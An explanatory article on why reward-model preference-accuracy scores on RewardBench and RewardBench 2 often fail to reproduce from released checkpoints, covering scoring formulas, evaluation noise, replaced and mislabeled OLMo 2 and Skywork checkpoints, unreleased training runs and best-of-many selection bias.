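# Why published reward model benchmark scores fail to reproduce from released checkpoints

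## Reward models, benchmark scores and what it means to reproduce one

A reward model is a machine learning model that scores the quality of an answer to a prompt with a single number. Companies and research groups use reward models to train language models and to choose among their answers. They judge a reward model by its preference accuracy, the percentage of test items on which it gives the highest score to the answer labelled best, and publish the result in papers and on leaderboards. Many also release a checkpoint, the model's weights saved at one point in a training run. Anyone with the hardware can download the checkpoint and rerun the benchmark, but the new percentage sometimes differs from the published one.

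### How developers build and use reward models

Developers usually build a reward model by copying a language model and replacing its final layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024, *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*). They then train the copy on comparisons, in which a person or a second language model has picked the better of two answers to the same prompt. Writers on AI safety often call a model trained this way a preference model.

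A language model reads text in numbered units called tokens and computes an output at each one. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes the standard recipe, which takes only the output at the last token, usually a special token that marks the end of the sequence, as the score for the whole answer.

The best-known use of reward models is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique that became famous with ChatGPT. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow users' questions. Next they collect human preferences and train a reward model on them. Finally, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimizer adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. RLHF is now one of several training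 stages that follow a model's initial training on raw text. It handles style and other preferences that are hard to quantify, while a newer kind of reinforcement learning handles tasks whose answers a developer can verify.

Developers also use reward models outside reinforcement learning. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one, with no change to any weights. Rejection sampling filters training data in much the same way. Developers generate several answers to each prompt in a set, rank them by score and train further on the best. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) describes both uses. Best-of-N sampling depends only on which answer scores highest, which is also all that a preference accuracy benchmark records.

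### From two scores to a probability

Training needs a rule that connects scores to human choices. Nearly all reward models of this kind use one that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons. If *r*(*x*, *y*) is the score for answer *y* to prompt *x*, the Bradley–Terry model puts the probability that people prefer answer 1 to answer 2 at

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

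The second form shows that the probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. When answer 1 is the preferred answer, that difference is called the margin. Training adjusts the weights to make the observed choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimizing the average of this loss over all the comparisons:

$$L = \log\left(1 + e^{\,r(x,y_{\text{rejected}}) - r(x,y_{\text{chosen}})}\right)$$

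Suppose the model gives the chosen answer 4.2 and the rejected one 1.6. The margin is 2.6, and *e* to the power −2.6 is about 0.074, so the probability is 1/1.074, or 93%, and the loss is about 0.07. If the scores were swapped, the probability of the choice people made would be 7% and the loss 2.67, so training would adjust the model strongly toward reversing that order.

Adding 100 to both scores would change neither the probability nor the loss. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains that a single score therefore has no fixed meaning and is not the probability that an answer is right. A score of 4.2 from one reward model is not comparable with a 4.2 from another.

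Preference accuracy throws away still more. A margin of 2.6 and a margin of 0.01 both count as one win, and a margin of −0.01 counts as a loss. A disturbance too small to matter for most pairs can flip the pairs whose margins lie near zero. The maintainers of the benchmark RewardBench describe this in a newsletter post, Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench*: the closer a model's average scores for chosen and rejected answers, the more easily noise changes its results. (The 4.2 and 1.6 above are close to the averages they recorded for a strong model.)

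### RewardBench and RewardBench 2

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released the RewardBench benchmark in March 2024. Ai2's launch announcement, *RewardBench* (2024), reports results for over 30 reward models, and the paper by Lambert and colleagues covers over 80. Each item consists of a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. The reward model scores the two answers separately, and the item counts as a win if the chosen answer scores higher, so random guessing would win 50% of items on average.

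The core of the benchmark has 2,985 such items in four sections: Chat (358), Chat Hard (456), Safety (740) and Reasoning (1,431). The pairs are meant to have a verifiable reason for the preference. In the programming items, for instance, the chosen answer is working code and the rejected one is the same code with a bug, sometimes differing by only a token or two. A fifth section collects older preference test sets and has half the weight of each of the other four in the final score.

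RewardBench also covers models that were not built to output a score, including those trained with direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Evaluators can score an answer by comparing its probability under the trained model with its probability under the reference model from which training started. Reproducing the score therefore requires the right reference model as well as the trained model.

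RewardBench 2, from 2025, is a harder benchmark with 1,865 prompts in six domains. Each prompt comes with four answers, one of which is right, so guessing yields 25%. Malik and colleagues found that reward models score about 20 points lower on it, on average, than on the first benchmark.

| Domain | Prompts | What marks the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | It is free of factual errors |
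| Precise instruction following | 160 | It obeys a checkable constraint, such as avoiding the letter "u" |
| Math | 183 | Its result is correct |
| Safety | 450 | It handles a risky request as a written rubric requires |
| Focus | 495 | It addresses the prompt and not a neighbouring one |
| Ties | 102 | Several answers are right, as with "Name a color of the rainbow" |

Preference accuracy measures how often a reward model agrees with a benchmark's labels, which can come from language models or people. For Factuality, GPT-4o sorted answers into accurate and inaccurate, and a second language model then picked the most accurate answer in each set of four. The researchers dropped the roughly 30% of items on which the two models disagreed. For Math, they checked every item by hand.

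The final score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores, even though the domains have different numbers of prompts (Ties has its own metric). One item in Precise instruction following therefore changes the final score by about 0.10 points, and one in Focus changes it by about 0.03. The paper's top-ranked model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, scores 84.1; weighting its domain scores by number of prompts would give 88.7.

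The Bradley–Terry formula needs an extension to handle four answers. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) uses the Plackett–Luce model, which divides the exponential of each score by the sum of all four exponentials. If the right answer scores 4.2 and each wrong one 1.6, the right answer has an 82% probability of coming first, compared with 93% if there were only one wrong answer. The official score does not use these probabilities and counts only whether the right answer came first.

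A published benchmark score is a better guide for choosing a reward model to rank answers than for choosing one to train a language model with. Malik and colleagues ran best-of-N sampling with 113 reward models and found a correlation of 0.87 between the benchmark score and the quality of the selected answers. The link was much looser in reinforcement learning. One reward model with a score of 72.9 raised the language model it trained only from 54.1 to 54.5 on a set of nine tasks, while another with a score of 49.8 raised it to 60.2. The second reward model started from Tulu 3 8B SFT, the same language model that was being trained. The first started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has the same base model but different later training.

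### What fixes a score

Between the stored file and the published percentage lie several components, and a change in any of them can change the result.

- The weights are the numbers the model learned in training, and a public repository may hold several stored versions of them, called revisions.
- The tokenizer is the program that cuts text into tokens.
- The chat template is the rule that turns a conversation into one string, with markers for who is speaking and special tokens for the beginning (BOS) and end (EOS) of the sequence.
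- The inference code loads the weights, fits texts of different lengths into one batch, computes the model's layers and reads off the score.
- Number precision is how many bits the computer spends on each value, commonly 16 or 32, and it determines how much rounding error builds up.
- The test data are the prompts, answers and labels in one version of the benchmark.
- The averaging rule turns wins and losses on single items into one figure.

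A leaderboard percentage alone specifies few of these. PyPI's *RewardBench* documents the official evaluation tool, in which the user sets the model, the chat template and the batch size (the number of texts processed at once). By default the tool applies the template stored with the tokenizer, but several example commands name a special template for a particular model. The tool has also changed between versions, and its version history includes a fix for a bug with the EOS token and another for a single reward model.

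Some developers supply the missing details. The model card for *OLMo 2 1124 7B RM*, one of Ai2's own reward models, contains the full chat template and includes a warning that the widely used Transformers library will stop with an error unless the user first registers an extra piece of code. Users will notice that error, but they may miss a wrong template, because the benchmark still runs to the end and reports a percentage.

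The test data also need a version number, because two scores reported for RewardBench 2 may be averages over different items. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reward Modeling*, a database of item-level results, lists 1,824 items for the benchmark, 41 fewer than the RewardBench 2 paper reports.

### Rerunning and retraining

"Reproducing" a score can mean two things. In an evaluation reproduction, someone runs the benchmark on the released weights and tries to obtain the published score. In retraining, someone trains a new model from the published recipe and runs the benchmark on that model.

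General definitions of reproducibility do not clearly separate retraining a model from rerunning an evaluation on its released weights. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (2025) adopts the Association for Computing Machinery's wording, which defines reproducibility as an independent group getting the same result with the authors' own artifacts, and replicability as the group getting it with artifacts it developed independently. Both retraining with the authors' code and data and rerunning the evaluation on their weights would count as reproducibility under that definition.

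Recent benchmarks that test whether AI agents can reproduce papers distinguish evaluating a released model from training it again. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) sorts papers by what their authors released. Papers in the "Run" tier have code, data and weights, so the agent only needs to execute or evaluate them. Those in the "Retrain" tier lack weights, so the agent must train the model first. *ReproBridge* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) counts 398 evaluation-only tasks and 631 that require the full procedure, and states that evaluation alone cannot show that anyone completed a training task.

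Retraining a reward model and rerunning its evaluation also fail for different reasons. Retraining depends on every choice in the recipe. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from one base model on one dataset, varying only the learning rate and the number of passes over the data, and scores on RewardBench 2 ranged from 49.8 to 63.5. Omitting those two settings from a recipe can therefore leave the score uncertain by almost 14 points. Rerunning the evaluation avoids this uncertainty because the released checkpoint already contains the trained weights. A failed retraining is therefore weak evidence against a published score, and reproducing the score from the checkpoint is no evidence that the recipe works.

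Outsiders cannot reproduce an evaluation on their own hardware without the model's weights. Lambert and colleagues put the scores of private companies' reward models on the public leaderboard but kept them out of the paper "because they are not reproducible".

### Why sampling error does not excuse a mismatch

People who find a gap of a point between two scores often put it down to statistical noise. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula on which that explanation would rest. For *n* items marked right or wrong and a share *p* right, the standard error is

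$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A score of 77% on a 985-item test has a standard error of 1.3 points, which gives a 95% interval of about 74.4% to 79.6%. A rerun at 76% would therefore seem to agree well with a published 77%.

But the formula assumes, as Miller states openly, that the items are a random draw from a much larger, unseen population. The 1.3 points describe how far the score would typically move if the benchmark's makers had drawn another 985 items of the same kind. That is useful for judging how good the model is in general, but someone who reruns the benchmark uses the same 985 items, so this source of variation is absent.

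Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the two sources of variation. Data noise comes from the choice of questions. Prediction noise comes from a model that answers the same question differently on different occasions, as chatbots do because they pick their words partly at random. Classifiers have little prediction noise, Wang notes, and a reward model that outputs a score works like a classifier: it draws no random words. The variance of the difference between two runs *A* and *B* on the same items makes the point exactly:

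$$\mathrm{Var}(A - B) = \mathrm{Var}(A) + \mathrm{Var}(B) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A, B)$$

If both runs get exactly the same items right, the covariance equals the variance and the expression is zero. The expected gap between a published score and a faithful rerun is therefore also zero, apart from floating-point rounding.

Rounding can sometimes change a score noticeably. When the RewardBench maintainers ran one model on 985 items and changed only the batch size, it got 753, 759 and 764 of them right, or 76.4%, 77.1% and 77.6%. All three results lie well inside the 95% interval, so a reader who checked only the interval would have missed that the computation caused the difference. The spread is large enough to matter on a leaderboard, because seven of the top models in the RewardBench 2 paper score between 75.3 and 76.5.

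ReproBridge (Wang et al.) treats a measured result as the sum of three terms, *Y* = *μ* + *D* + *ε*, where *μ* is the expected result of the experiment as specified, *D* is a constant shift caused by departing from the specification, and *ε* is random variation. Repeating the measurement averages out *ε* but doesn't change *D*. When a reward model is rerun, *ε* is close to zero, so a mismatch is nearly all *D*, and repeated runs with the wrong chat template will give the same wrong score.

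## Checkpoints that were replaced, renamed or mislabeled

A rerun can miss the published score because it uses different weights, even when the user has copied the model's name correctly. Developers sometimes publish a new model under the old model's name or make mistakes when describing the weights they release.

### How a name leads to a set of weights

Most developers of open models publish them on the Hub, a website run by Hugging Face. The Hub is a collection of Git repositories, according to Hugging Face's *Create and manage a repository*. Git keeps the past versions of a project. Each saved change is called a commit, and Git identifies it with a unique 40-character hash. A branch is a label that moves to the newest commit whenever someone adds one, and the default branch is called "main".

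A user who gives only a model's name gets the newest version on the main branch. To get a particular version, the user sets the "revision" option to a branch, tag or commit hash, according to Hugging Face's *Download files from the Hub*. A tag, such as "v1.0", marks one state of the repository, but the owner can delete it and recreate it on a different commit, so only the hash fixes the version. The download function needs the full 40-character hash, not the seven-character form shown on the Hub's pages.

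The same script can therefore load different weights on different days, or on two computers on the same day. The Hugging Face forum thread *Purpose of commit_hash in PreTrainedModel.from_pretrained* explains that the software stores downloaded files in a folder named after their commit and separately records which commit "main" stood for. A computer without internet access has only that old record. The thread also describes a weakness in the Transformers library. One function downloads a whole repository from a single commit, but when Transformers fetches files one at a time, each request can still use the label "main". If the developer uploads a new version halfway through, the user could in principle end up with files from two versions.

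When an owner renames a repository, the Hub redirects links from the old name to the new one. In *How to prevent automatic redirection of repo url?*, the forum user patrickramos described creating a new repository under the old name and still being redirected to the renamed one. Someone replied that the browser's cache was to blame and mentioned a fix, so the old name should now open the newly created repository. GitHub also redirects links to renamed repositories, and its page *renaming a repository* warns owners not to reuse the original name.

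### The OLMo 2 replacement

Ai2 reused names in this way. OLMo 2 is a family of open language models that Ai2 first released in two sizes, about 7 billion and 13 billion weights. The base models have had only initial training on text, and the post-trained models have also learned to follow instructions. Ai2 released a reward model, OLMo-2-1124-7B-RM, with the post-trained models. The commit history in Ai2's *OLMo-2-1124-7B-RM-Preview* (2024) dates the original upload to 26 November 2024.

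In a note dated 3 January 2025, Ai2 said that its post-trained models had used different pre-tokenization from its base models. It had trained new post-trained models and published them under the original names. The old models remained available under names ending in "-preview".

Pre-tokenization is the first cut that a tokenizer makes. It splits a text into rough "words", and the final tokens are parts of those words, as Hugging Face's *The tokenization pipeline* puts it. No token can cross one of these cuts. Hugging Face's *Components* lists several splitting rules, and two of them treat the text "Hello there!" differently:

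| Rule | Pieces |
|---|---|
| Split at word boundaries | Hello · there · ! |
| Split only at spaces | Hello · there! |

Suppose that the tokenizer's vocabulary has entries for "Hello", "there", "!" and "there!". The first rule always splits "there!" into two tokens, while the second can keep it as one. The same text and vocabulary can therefore give the model three numbers for "Hello there!" under the first rule and two under the second. A model trained on text split by one rule will have rarely or never seen some of the sequences that the other produces.

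The OLMo 2 base models use the pre-tokenizer and vocabulary of cl100k, the tokenizer OpenAI developed for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025, *2 OLMo 2 Furious*). According to Ai2's *OLMo 2 Preview Post-trained Models* page, the old post-trained models' tokenizer caused a variation in pre-tokenization because it did not use Hugging Face's "fast" implementation. That page collects six of the old models but not the old reward model, which has its own "-preview" repository.

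Ai2 uploaded the new weights before the note appeared. A copy of the repository page from 8 January 2025 shows the upload as 21 days old, which puts it around 18 December 2024. If the repository was already public, people who downloaded the reward model in the following two weeks got the new weights with no notice of the change.

### What the replacement does to an earlier score

If a paper from early December 2024 reports a RewardBench score for OLMo-2-1124-7B-RM, the score belongs to the model that now has "-preview" in its name. A reader who downloads OLMo-2-1124-7B-RM today will get a different model, so their score can differ from the published one even if both are correct.

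To reproduce the paper's score, a reader would have to load both the weights and the tokenizer from the preview repository. Those weights were trained on text tokenized the old way, so combining them with the corrected tokenizer would create a system that matches neither of Ai2's releases.

A commit hash in the paper would have exposed the problem. The old upload's hash begins with e85f016. The new upload is in a separate repository, and its hash begins with 5e9b0dd. When a user requests a version that a repository lacks, the software stops with a "Revision Not Found" error, as in a log posted in *How to deal with OSError?*. Requesting the old hash under the reused name should therefore produce an error instead of a misleading score.

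The loading example on the preview model's page still uses the old name, so it now requests the new model. The example also relies on special code for the old model format, so it may fail before it loads anything. The model catalogue PromptLayer has an entry under the reused name that matches Ai2's old description, including the listing of the paper as "Forthcoming".

Ai2's figures don't show how much the replacement changed the reward model's preference accuracy. On the preview page, Ai2 says it did not benchmark the old reward model because it used it only as a starting point for the value model, which estimates how much reward an answer will earn in the final stage of reinforcement learning. The results table on the new model's page has no reward model score either.

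Ai2 did publish results for the language models before and after the replacement. These are averages over ten tests:

| Language model | Old version | New version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B after supervised fine-tuning | 50.0 | 50.2 | +0.2 |
| 7B after DPO | 55.0 | 54.2 | −0.8 |
| 7B final | 55.7 | 54.8 | −0.9 |
| 13B after supervised fine-tuning | 55.7 | 55.3 | −0.4 |
| 13B after DPO | 61.0 | 60.6 | −0.4 |
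| 13B final | 61.4 | 62.0 | +0.6 |

Scores on individual tests changed more. The final 7B model fell from 75.6 to 72.3 on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, while the 7B model after supervised fine-tuning rose from 71.2 to 74.6 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. These changes show roughly how much a model's scores can change while its name stays the same. They do not isolate the effect of pre-tokenization, because Ai2 retrained the models and any retraining changes scores.

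Ai2 trained the old reward model on a slightly different mix of preference data from the one it used for DPO, and used that reward model for both the 7B and 13B language models. For the new release, Walsh and colleagues trained a separate reward model for each size, on the 7B and 13B preference datasets. Benchmarking the old and new 7B reward models side by side would not separate the effects of the tokenizer, the data and the new training run.

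### Errors in model cards

The model card for the new 7B reward model is inconsistent about which model it was trained from. It is described in the text as a post-trained variant of the 13B model, but the card's machine-readable metadata, visible in a copy of Ai2's source file, lists the 7B model after supervised fine-tuning as its parent. The same sentence appears in the card for Ai2's *OLMo-2-1124-13B-RM*, where it is correct, so someone probably copied it from one card to the other.

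The file sizes show that the metadata is right. The first of the three weight files on Ai2's page is 4.97 gigabytes, so three files of that size would total about 15 gigabytes. Storing 13 billion weights at 16 bits each would take 26 gigabytes.

The copied sentence also mentions "further DPO training", which might lead a reader to look for a DPO reference model. This reward model doesn't need one because it outputs a score directly. The metadata also wrongly classes the reward model as a text generator. The usage example on the Hub page loads the model as a classifier but then tries to generate 40 tokens of text, which doesn't produce a reward score.

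The results table is also easy to misread, because it appears under the heading "Performance" on a reward model's page but lists only language models. The old card included a sentence explaining that Ai2 had not benchmarked the reward model, and the new card omits it. A hurried reader could mistake 54.8, the average for the final 7B language model, for a reward model score.

The card and the paper disagree even on the language models' scores. Walsh and colleagues report averages of 55.2 for the final 7B model and 62.4 for the final 13B model, while the card has 54.8 and 62.0. Nine of the ten test results are identical for each model, so the whole gap comes from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, on which the paper has 51.4 and 63.0 and the card has 46.6 and 58.8. Someone who reproduced one official figure exactly would appear to have failed to reproduce the other.

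### Version labels in other releases

Skywork released its first two reward models in 2024 without version numbers. One of them, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, led the RewardBench leaderboard that September with a score of 93.8. The text of its model card calls the training data the "Skywork Reward Data Collection", also without a version number. After overlap was found between this data and the benchmark, Skywork issued a version 0.2, so the first release needed a label to distinguish it. The repository now links to a dataset whose name ends in "v0.1", but the model's name still has no version number.

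The date of the relabeling is uncertain. The repository's file listing shows that Skywork uploaded the weights about two months before it last edited the card, but not which edit added the dataset label. "v0.1" today means the release without a version number. Skywork-Reward-V2, which includes the top-ranked model in the RewardBench 2 paper, is a later series, separate from version 0.2.

A commit hash is enough to retrieve the same files again, but a new hash does not necessarily mean new weights. In the Skywork listing, the repository had 20 commits, and the most recent one changed only the card. In the old OLMo 2 reward model's repository, a bot later added a copy of the weights in another file format, according to the file list in Ai2's *OLMo-2-1124-7B-RM-Preview*.

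Ai2 used revisions in another way for the reward models it released with RewardBench 2, a set of 70 checkpoints. Within one repository, the revisions are separate training runs, not successive corrections of one model. An early card, which survives on a mirror site, covers the reward models that Ai2 built on Llama 3.1 70B Instruct:

| Revision | Learning rate | Passes over the data | RewardBench 2 score |
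|---|---|---|---|
| main | 0.000003 | 1 | 76.1 |
| 1 | 0.000003 | 1 | 75.7 |
| 2 | 0.000001 | 1 | 73.1 |

A user who doesn't specify a revision gets main. If the score being reproduced came from revision 2, the rerun will score 3 points too high, even though the model name matches. The model card lists the same training data and settings for main and revision 1, so readers can't tell from it why the scores of those two versions differ.

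Ai2 had not finished this model card when someone copied it. The title was still the placeholder MODEL_NAME_HERE, and another placeholder stood in for the base model's name. The metadata and the code example identified the model, so a careful reader could work out which one the table described. But the code example would have failed as written because it lacked the part of the command that loads a stored model.

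Benchmarks can have more than one name too. The ICLR website lists the RewardBench 2 paper as *RewardEval*, with an abstract that matches the original apart from the name. A search for scores under one name can miss results under the other.

For its later Olmo 3 models, Ai2 maintained several tokenizers with names ending in "-dev" or "-release". *Olmo 3 & Olmo Hybrid* specifies which one to use for each stage of training, evaluation and release, and provides a script that compares tokenizers. Such names reduce ambiguity only if people who publish scores also state which tokenizer they used.

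### Replaced models and swapped files

A developer could also upload the wrong file, and the published score would then belong to a checkpoint that never appeared under that name. The evidence shows replaced models and bad labels, but the histories of the OLMo 2, Skywork and RewardBench 2 repositories contain no confirmed case of a wrong upload. The discussion page for Ai2's new OLMo 2 reward model had only one thread, in which a bot offered to convert the weights to another format.

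Such a mistake may have happened elsewhere, and outsiders would find it hard to recognize because a wrong checkpoint from the same project would load normally and produce a plausible score. The Hub displays a SHA-256 hash computed from the contents of each large file, but this identifies only the file that the developer uploaded. To rule out a swap, the developer would also have to publish the hash of the file it evaluated with the score.

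## Unreleased training runs and the choice of the best one

Evaluating a released checkpoint can fail to reproduce the published score even with the right repository and commit, because the score may come from a different training run. Developers usually train a reward model more than once, varying the settings and repeating runs, then choose which weights to release and which score to report. The reported score may be an average over several runs or come from a run whose weights the developer never released. It may also be the highest of many scores. If the developer released the weights from that highest-scoring run, evaluating them reproduces the score, but training a new model from the same recipe will usually produce a lower one.

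Ai2's work on RewardBench 2 is useful for studying unreleased training runs because Ai2 published so much of it. Malik and colleagues trained 120 reward models from nine starting models, using three learning rates and one to three passes over the data. They trained each model on about 270,000 comparisons from Ai2's Tulu project, 80,000 selected by Skywork, or both sets. Ai2 released 70 of the resulting checkpoints.

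### Averages over several runs

Two runs with the same settings end with different weights because training involves chance. The seed, the number that starts the random number generator, determines things like the order of the training examples and the starting values of the new scoring layer. Researchers often train with several seeds and report the average score. This describes a recipe better than a single run does, but there may be no checkpoint with that score. For example, Malik and colleagues list two reward models that score 72.9 and 71.9, both built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with the same data, learning rate and number of passes. An average of 72.4 would be a fair figure for the recipe, but neither model would reproduce it.

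*ConvMemory v2* (Pan, 2026) documents a mismatch of this kind, though in a reranker rather than a reward model. An earlier program picks ten stored memories of past conversations that may help with a question, and the reranker scores and orders them. Pan measures the result by mean reciprocal rank, which is the average score across questions. A question scores 1 if the first correct memory is at the top, 1/2 if it is second, 1/3 if it is third, and so on.

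The headline figure of 0.6560 is an average over five seeds, but the original experiment did not save the models. Pan later exported and published a checkpoint from the same recipe, using seed 7, one of the original five. According to the paper, 0.6560 is an estimate for the method, not a measurement of the downloadable model. Single runs vary with a standard deviation of about 0.009, so a faithful test of one model could easily give anything from 0.638 to 0.674.

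The seed in Pan's experiment also determines how the conversations are split between training and test sets. Running the published checkpoint on all five test sets would probably mean testing it on conversations from its own training data. The only fair test uses the conversations held out under seed 7, and Pan gives no separate score for those.

The average of five runs also varies. A second set of five, trained for another experiment in the same paper, averaged 0.6677, which differs from the first set's average by 0.012. Pan puts this gap at about 1.3 standard deviations, but that uses the standard deviation of single runs, about 0.009. The difference between two independent five-run averages has a standard deviation of about 0.009 × √(2/5), or 0.0057, so the gap is about two standard deviations. Chance could still explain it, as could an unnoticed difference between the two experiment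 scripts.

### Scores without weights

At least 50 of Ai2's 120 reward models are missing from the release, including what seems to be the best small model in Ai2's paper. The release consists of seven sets, one for each starting model. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes all seven as trained from various Llama 3.1 models, which leaves out the two Qwen 2.5 7B models among the nine starting models. The reward model built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct scored 73.3, ahead of the 72.8 scored by Ai2's best released 8B model. The ranking of leading models in Ai2's paper, which marks those that Ai2 trained and released, includes scores as low as 72.5 but omits the Qwen-based model.

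A list of settings does not always identify a run. Malik and colleagues deliberately trained a few reward models on comparisons with the labels swapped, so the worse answer was marked as better. One of these models scored 6.1, below the 25 expected from guessing. It has the same listed starting model, data, learning rate and number of passes as a normal model that scored 60.0. Readers can tell the two apart only from the heading and caption.

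Comparison tables also include scores for models that only their developers could test. Liu and colleagues compare their reward models with rivals on seven benchmarks and use a dash to mark unreleased models. J1-Llama-70B has a dash for RewardBench 2 but a score of 93.3 on the original RewardBench. If its weights were unavailable, the 93.3 must have come from its developers.

A paper can also report results from both early and final versions of its model. Liu and colleagues trained an 8B model on 290,000 pairs, 1.8% of a 16-million-pair dataset, that beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70B parameters. That result used preliminary versions of both the model and the data. The released 8B model was trained in a later run on 26 million pairs.

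### The best of six runs

For each starting model, Ai2 made the best reward model it had obtained the "main" revision. The Allen Institute for AI's *Model Card for Llama-3.1-8B-Base-RM-RB2* lists six revisions, all trained on the combined data:

| Learning rate | One pass over the data | Two passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 53.4 (revision 5) | 61.1 (revision 1) |
| 0.000003 | 61.0 (revision 2) | 64.9 (main) |
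| 0.00002 | 58.2 (revision 3) | 56.0 (revision 4) |

The six scores average 59.1, so `main` is 5.8 points above the average. A user who loaded another revision by mistake would get a score 3.8 to 11.5 points lower than that of `main`.

No two of these runs differ only in their seed, so the 5.8 points do not measure random variation between seeds. A second pass over the data raised the score by 7.7 points at the lowest learning rate and by 3.9 at the middle one, and lowered it by 2.2 at the highest. Most of these differences would probably recur if Ai2 repeated the experiment.

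Several other figures in the RewardBench 2 paper are the highest of several results. The comparison of starting models uses the top reward model, across all settings and seeds, for each combination of starting model and data. The reinforcement learning results, such as the 60.2 reached by one language model, are for the best intermediate checkpoint over a variety of settings. Malik and colleagues tested chatbots as judges with two ways of asking for a verdict and reported the higher score for each chatbot. Someone who reruns the test with the other prompt should expect a lower score.

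### Why the best score is a poor forecast

If the best checkpoint is released, its score should reproduce apart from small differences in the computation, because the weights already reflect whatever luck the training run had. Even these small differences can be visible. Malik and colleagues print two sets of RewardBench 2 scores for the same 17 models, and the scores differ for 12 of them, by 0.1 to 0.6 points. A new training run will have different luck, so its score may differ for that reason too.

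Suppose that a developer trains the same recipe *k* times, and that the scores follow a normal distribution with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*. The expected value of the highest score is

$$E[\max] = \mu + c_k\,\sigma$$

where *c* depends only on the number of runs:

| Runs | *c* | Excess over the mean if *σ* = 0.6 | Excess if *σ* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| 6 | 1.27 | 0.8 | 2.5 |
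| 20 | 1.87 | 1.1 | 3.7 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.5 | 5.0 |

If the recipe's true average is 70 and *σ* is 0.6, the best of 20 runs will score about 71.1. The developer can honestly publish that score with those weights, and evaluating the weights again will confirm it. But a new training run of the same recipe has an expected score of 70 and a 1 in 21 chance of beating the best of the 20.

The standard deviation of about 0.6 points is a rough estimate for RewardBench 2, based on three pairs of scores. Malik and colleagues' results include two pairs of runs with identical listed settings, which differ by 0.9 and 1.0 points, and the main revision and revision 1 of the Llama 70B reward model differ by 0.4. Three pairs are a small sample, but Liu and colleagues found similar differences when they trained reward models on three comparable subsets of their data, with average benchmark scores at most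 0.6 points apart.

With noise of that size, luck explains very little of the 64.9 in the Llama base example, because the best run led the next by 3.8 points. Retraining with the same data, learning rate and number of passes should give a score within about a point of 64.9. Someone who knows only that Ai2 trained on the combined data, and picks the other settings at random from the six combinations, should expect about 59.1.

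Readers could not tell from the scores alone which case applies. The scores have a standard deviation of 4.1, and the highest of six random draws with that spread around a mean of 59.1 would be about 64.3 on average, close to the actual 64.9. Six runs of one recipe, differing only by chance, could produce the same list. To tell whether the best run had a better recipe or was just lucky, readers need the settings of each run and some repeated runs.

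The forecast matters because Malik and colleagues advise readers to "take the recipe" of a top model and not the checkpoint. They say reward models work best in reinforcement learning when they share a lineage with the language model they train. But a reader who follows this advice may have to start from a different model, which changes the score far more than a different seed does. With the combined data, the best reward models built on 7B and 8B models scored between 64.9 and 73.3.

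Developers can avoid the upward bias by choosing the best run on one dataset and reporting its score on another. Luck on the first dataset then does not tend to raise the score on the second, unless the two share items.

### What Skywork released from its second series

Liu and colleagues chose checkpoints this way while building the training data for Skywork-Reward-V2. They combined public preference datasets from more than 40 sources on Hugging Face into SynPref-40M, a collection of 40 million comparisons. Many of the labels were unreliable, so they spent most of their effort deciding which ones to trust.

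The first stage covered about a million comparisons in eight rounds. In each round, people labelled some pairs ("gold") under a strict protocol, with search engines and language models as aids, and language models labelled other pairs ("silver"). The researchers then trained a reward model on the silver pairs, tested its checkpoints on the gold pairs, and carried forward the one with the highest accuracy.

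Next, the researchers looked for new pairs that resembled the reward model's mistakes. If the model assigned a probability *p* of 50% or less to the answer that people preferred, they fetched eight similar pairs. If *p* was above 50%, they fetched 8 × (1 − *p*) pairs, rounded up, so four pairs at 60% and one at 93%. Language models labelled the new pairs after seeing similar examples with human labels, and the next round began.

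The second stage was automatic. Liu and colleagues trained a separate "gold" reward model on all the pairs that people had verified. They kept a pair from the remaining pool if its original label agreed with the gold model and with either the language models or the best reward model from the first stage. This left 26 million pairs, which they used to train seven of the eight models in the series. For the eighth, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M, they also used discarded pairs with the chosen and rejected answers swapped.

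The weights of all eight models are public. The project page, Skywork AI's *Skywork-Reward-V2*, had a Hugging Face link for each of them in a copy from April 2026. Much of what produced them is missing:

| Item | Release status |
|---|---|
| Weights of the eight models, including the 40M version | Public |
| Example code for scoring answers | Public |
| The 80,000 comparisons that started the first round | Public, from Skywork's first series |
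| The 26 million selected pairs and the full 40 million | No download listed |
| The human "gold" labels | No download listed |
| The "gold" reward model | No download listed |

Readers of the paper could think the data had been released, because Liu and colleagues write that the licences of their sources permit redistribution and that they maintain licence and attribution files for the dataset. But in their list of contributions they "release" only the models, while they "collect and curate" the data. In July 2025, Zhilin Wang wrote in *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead* that Skywork had not released the data and had no current plans to do so.

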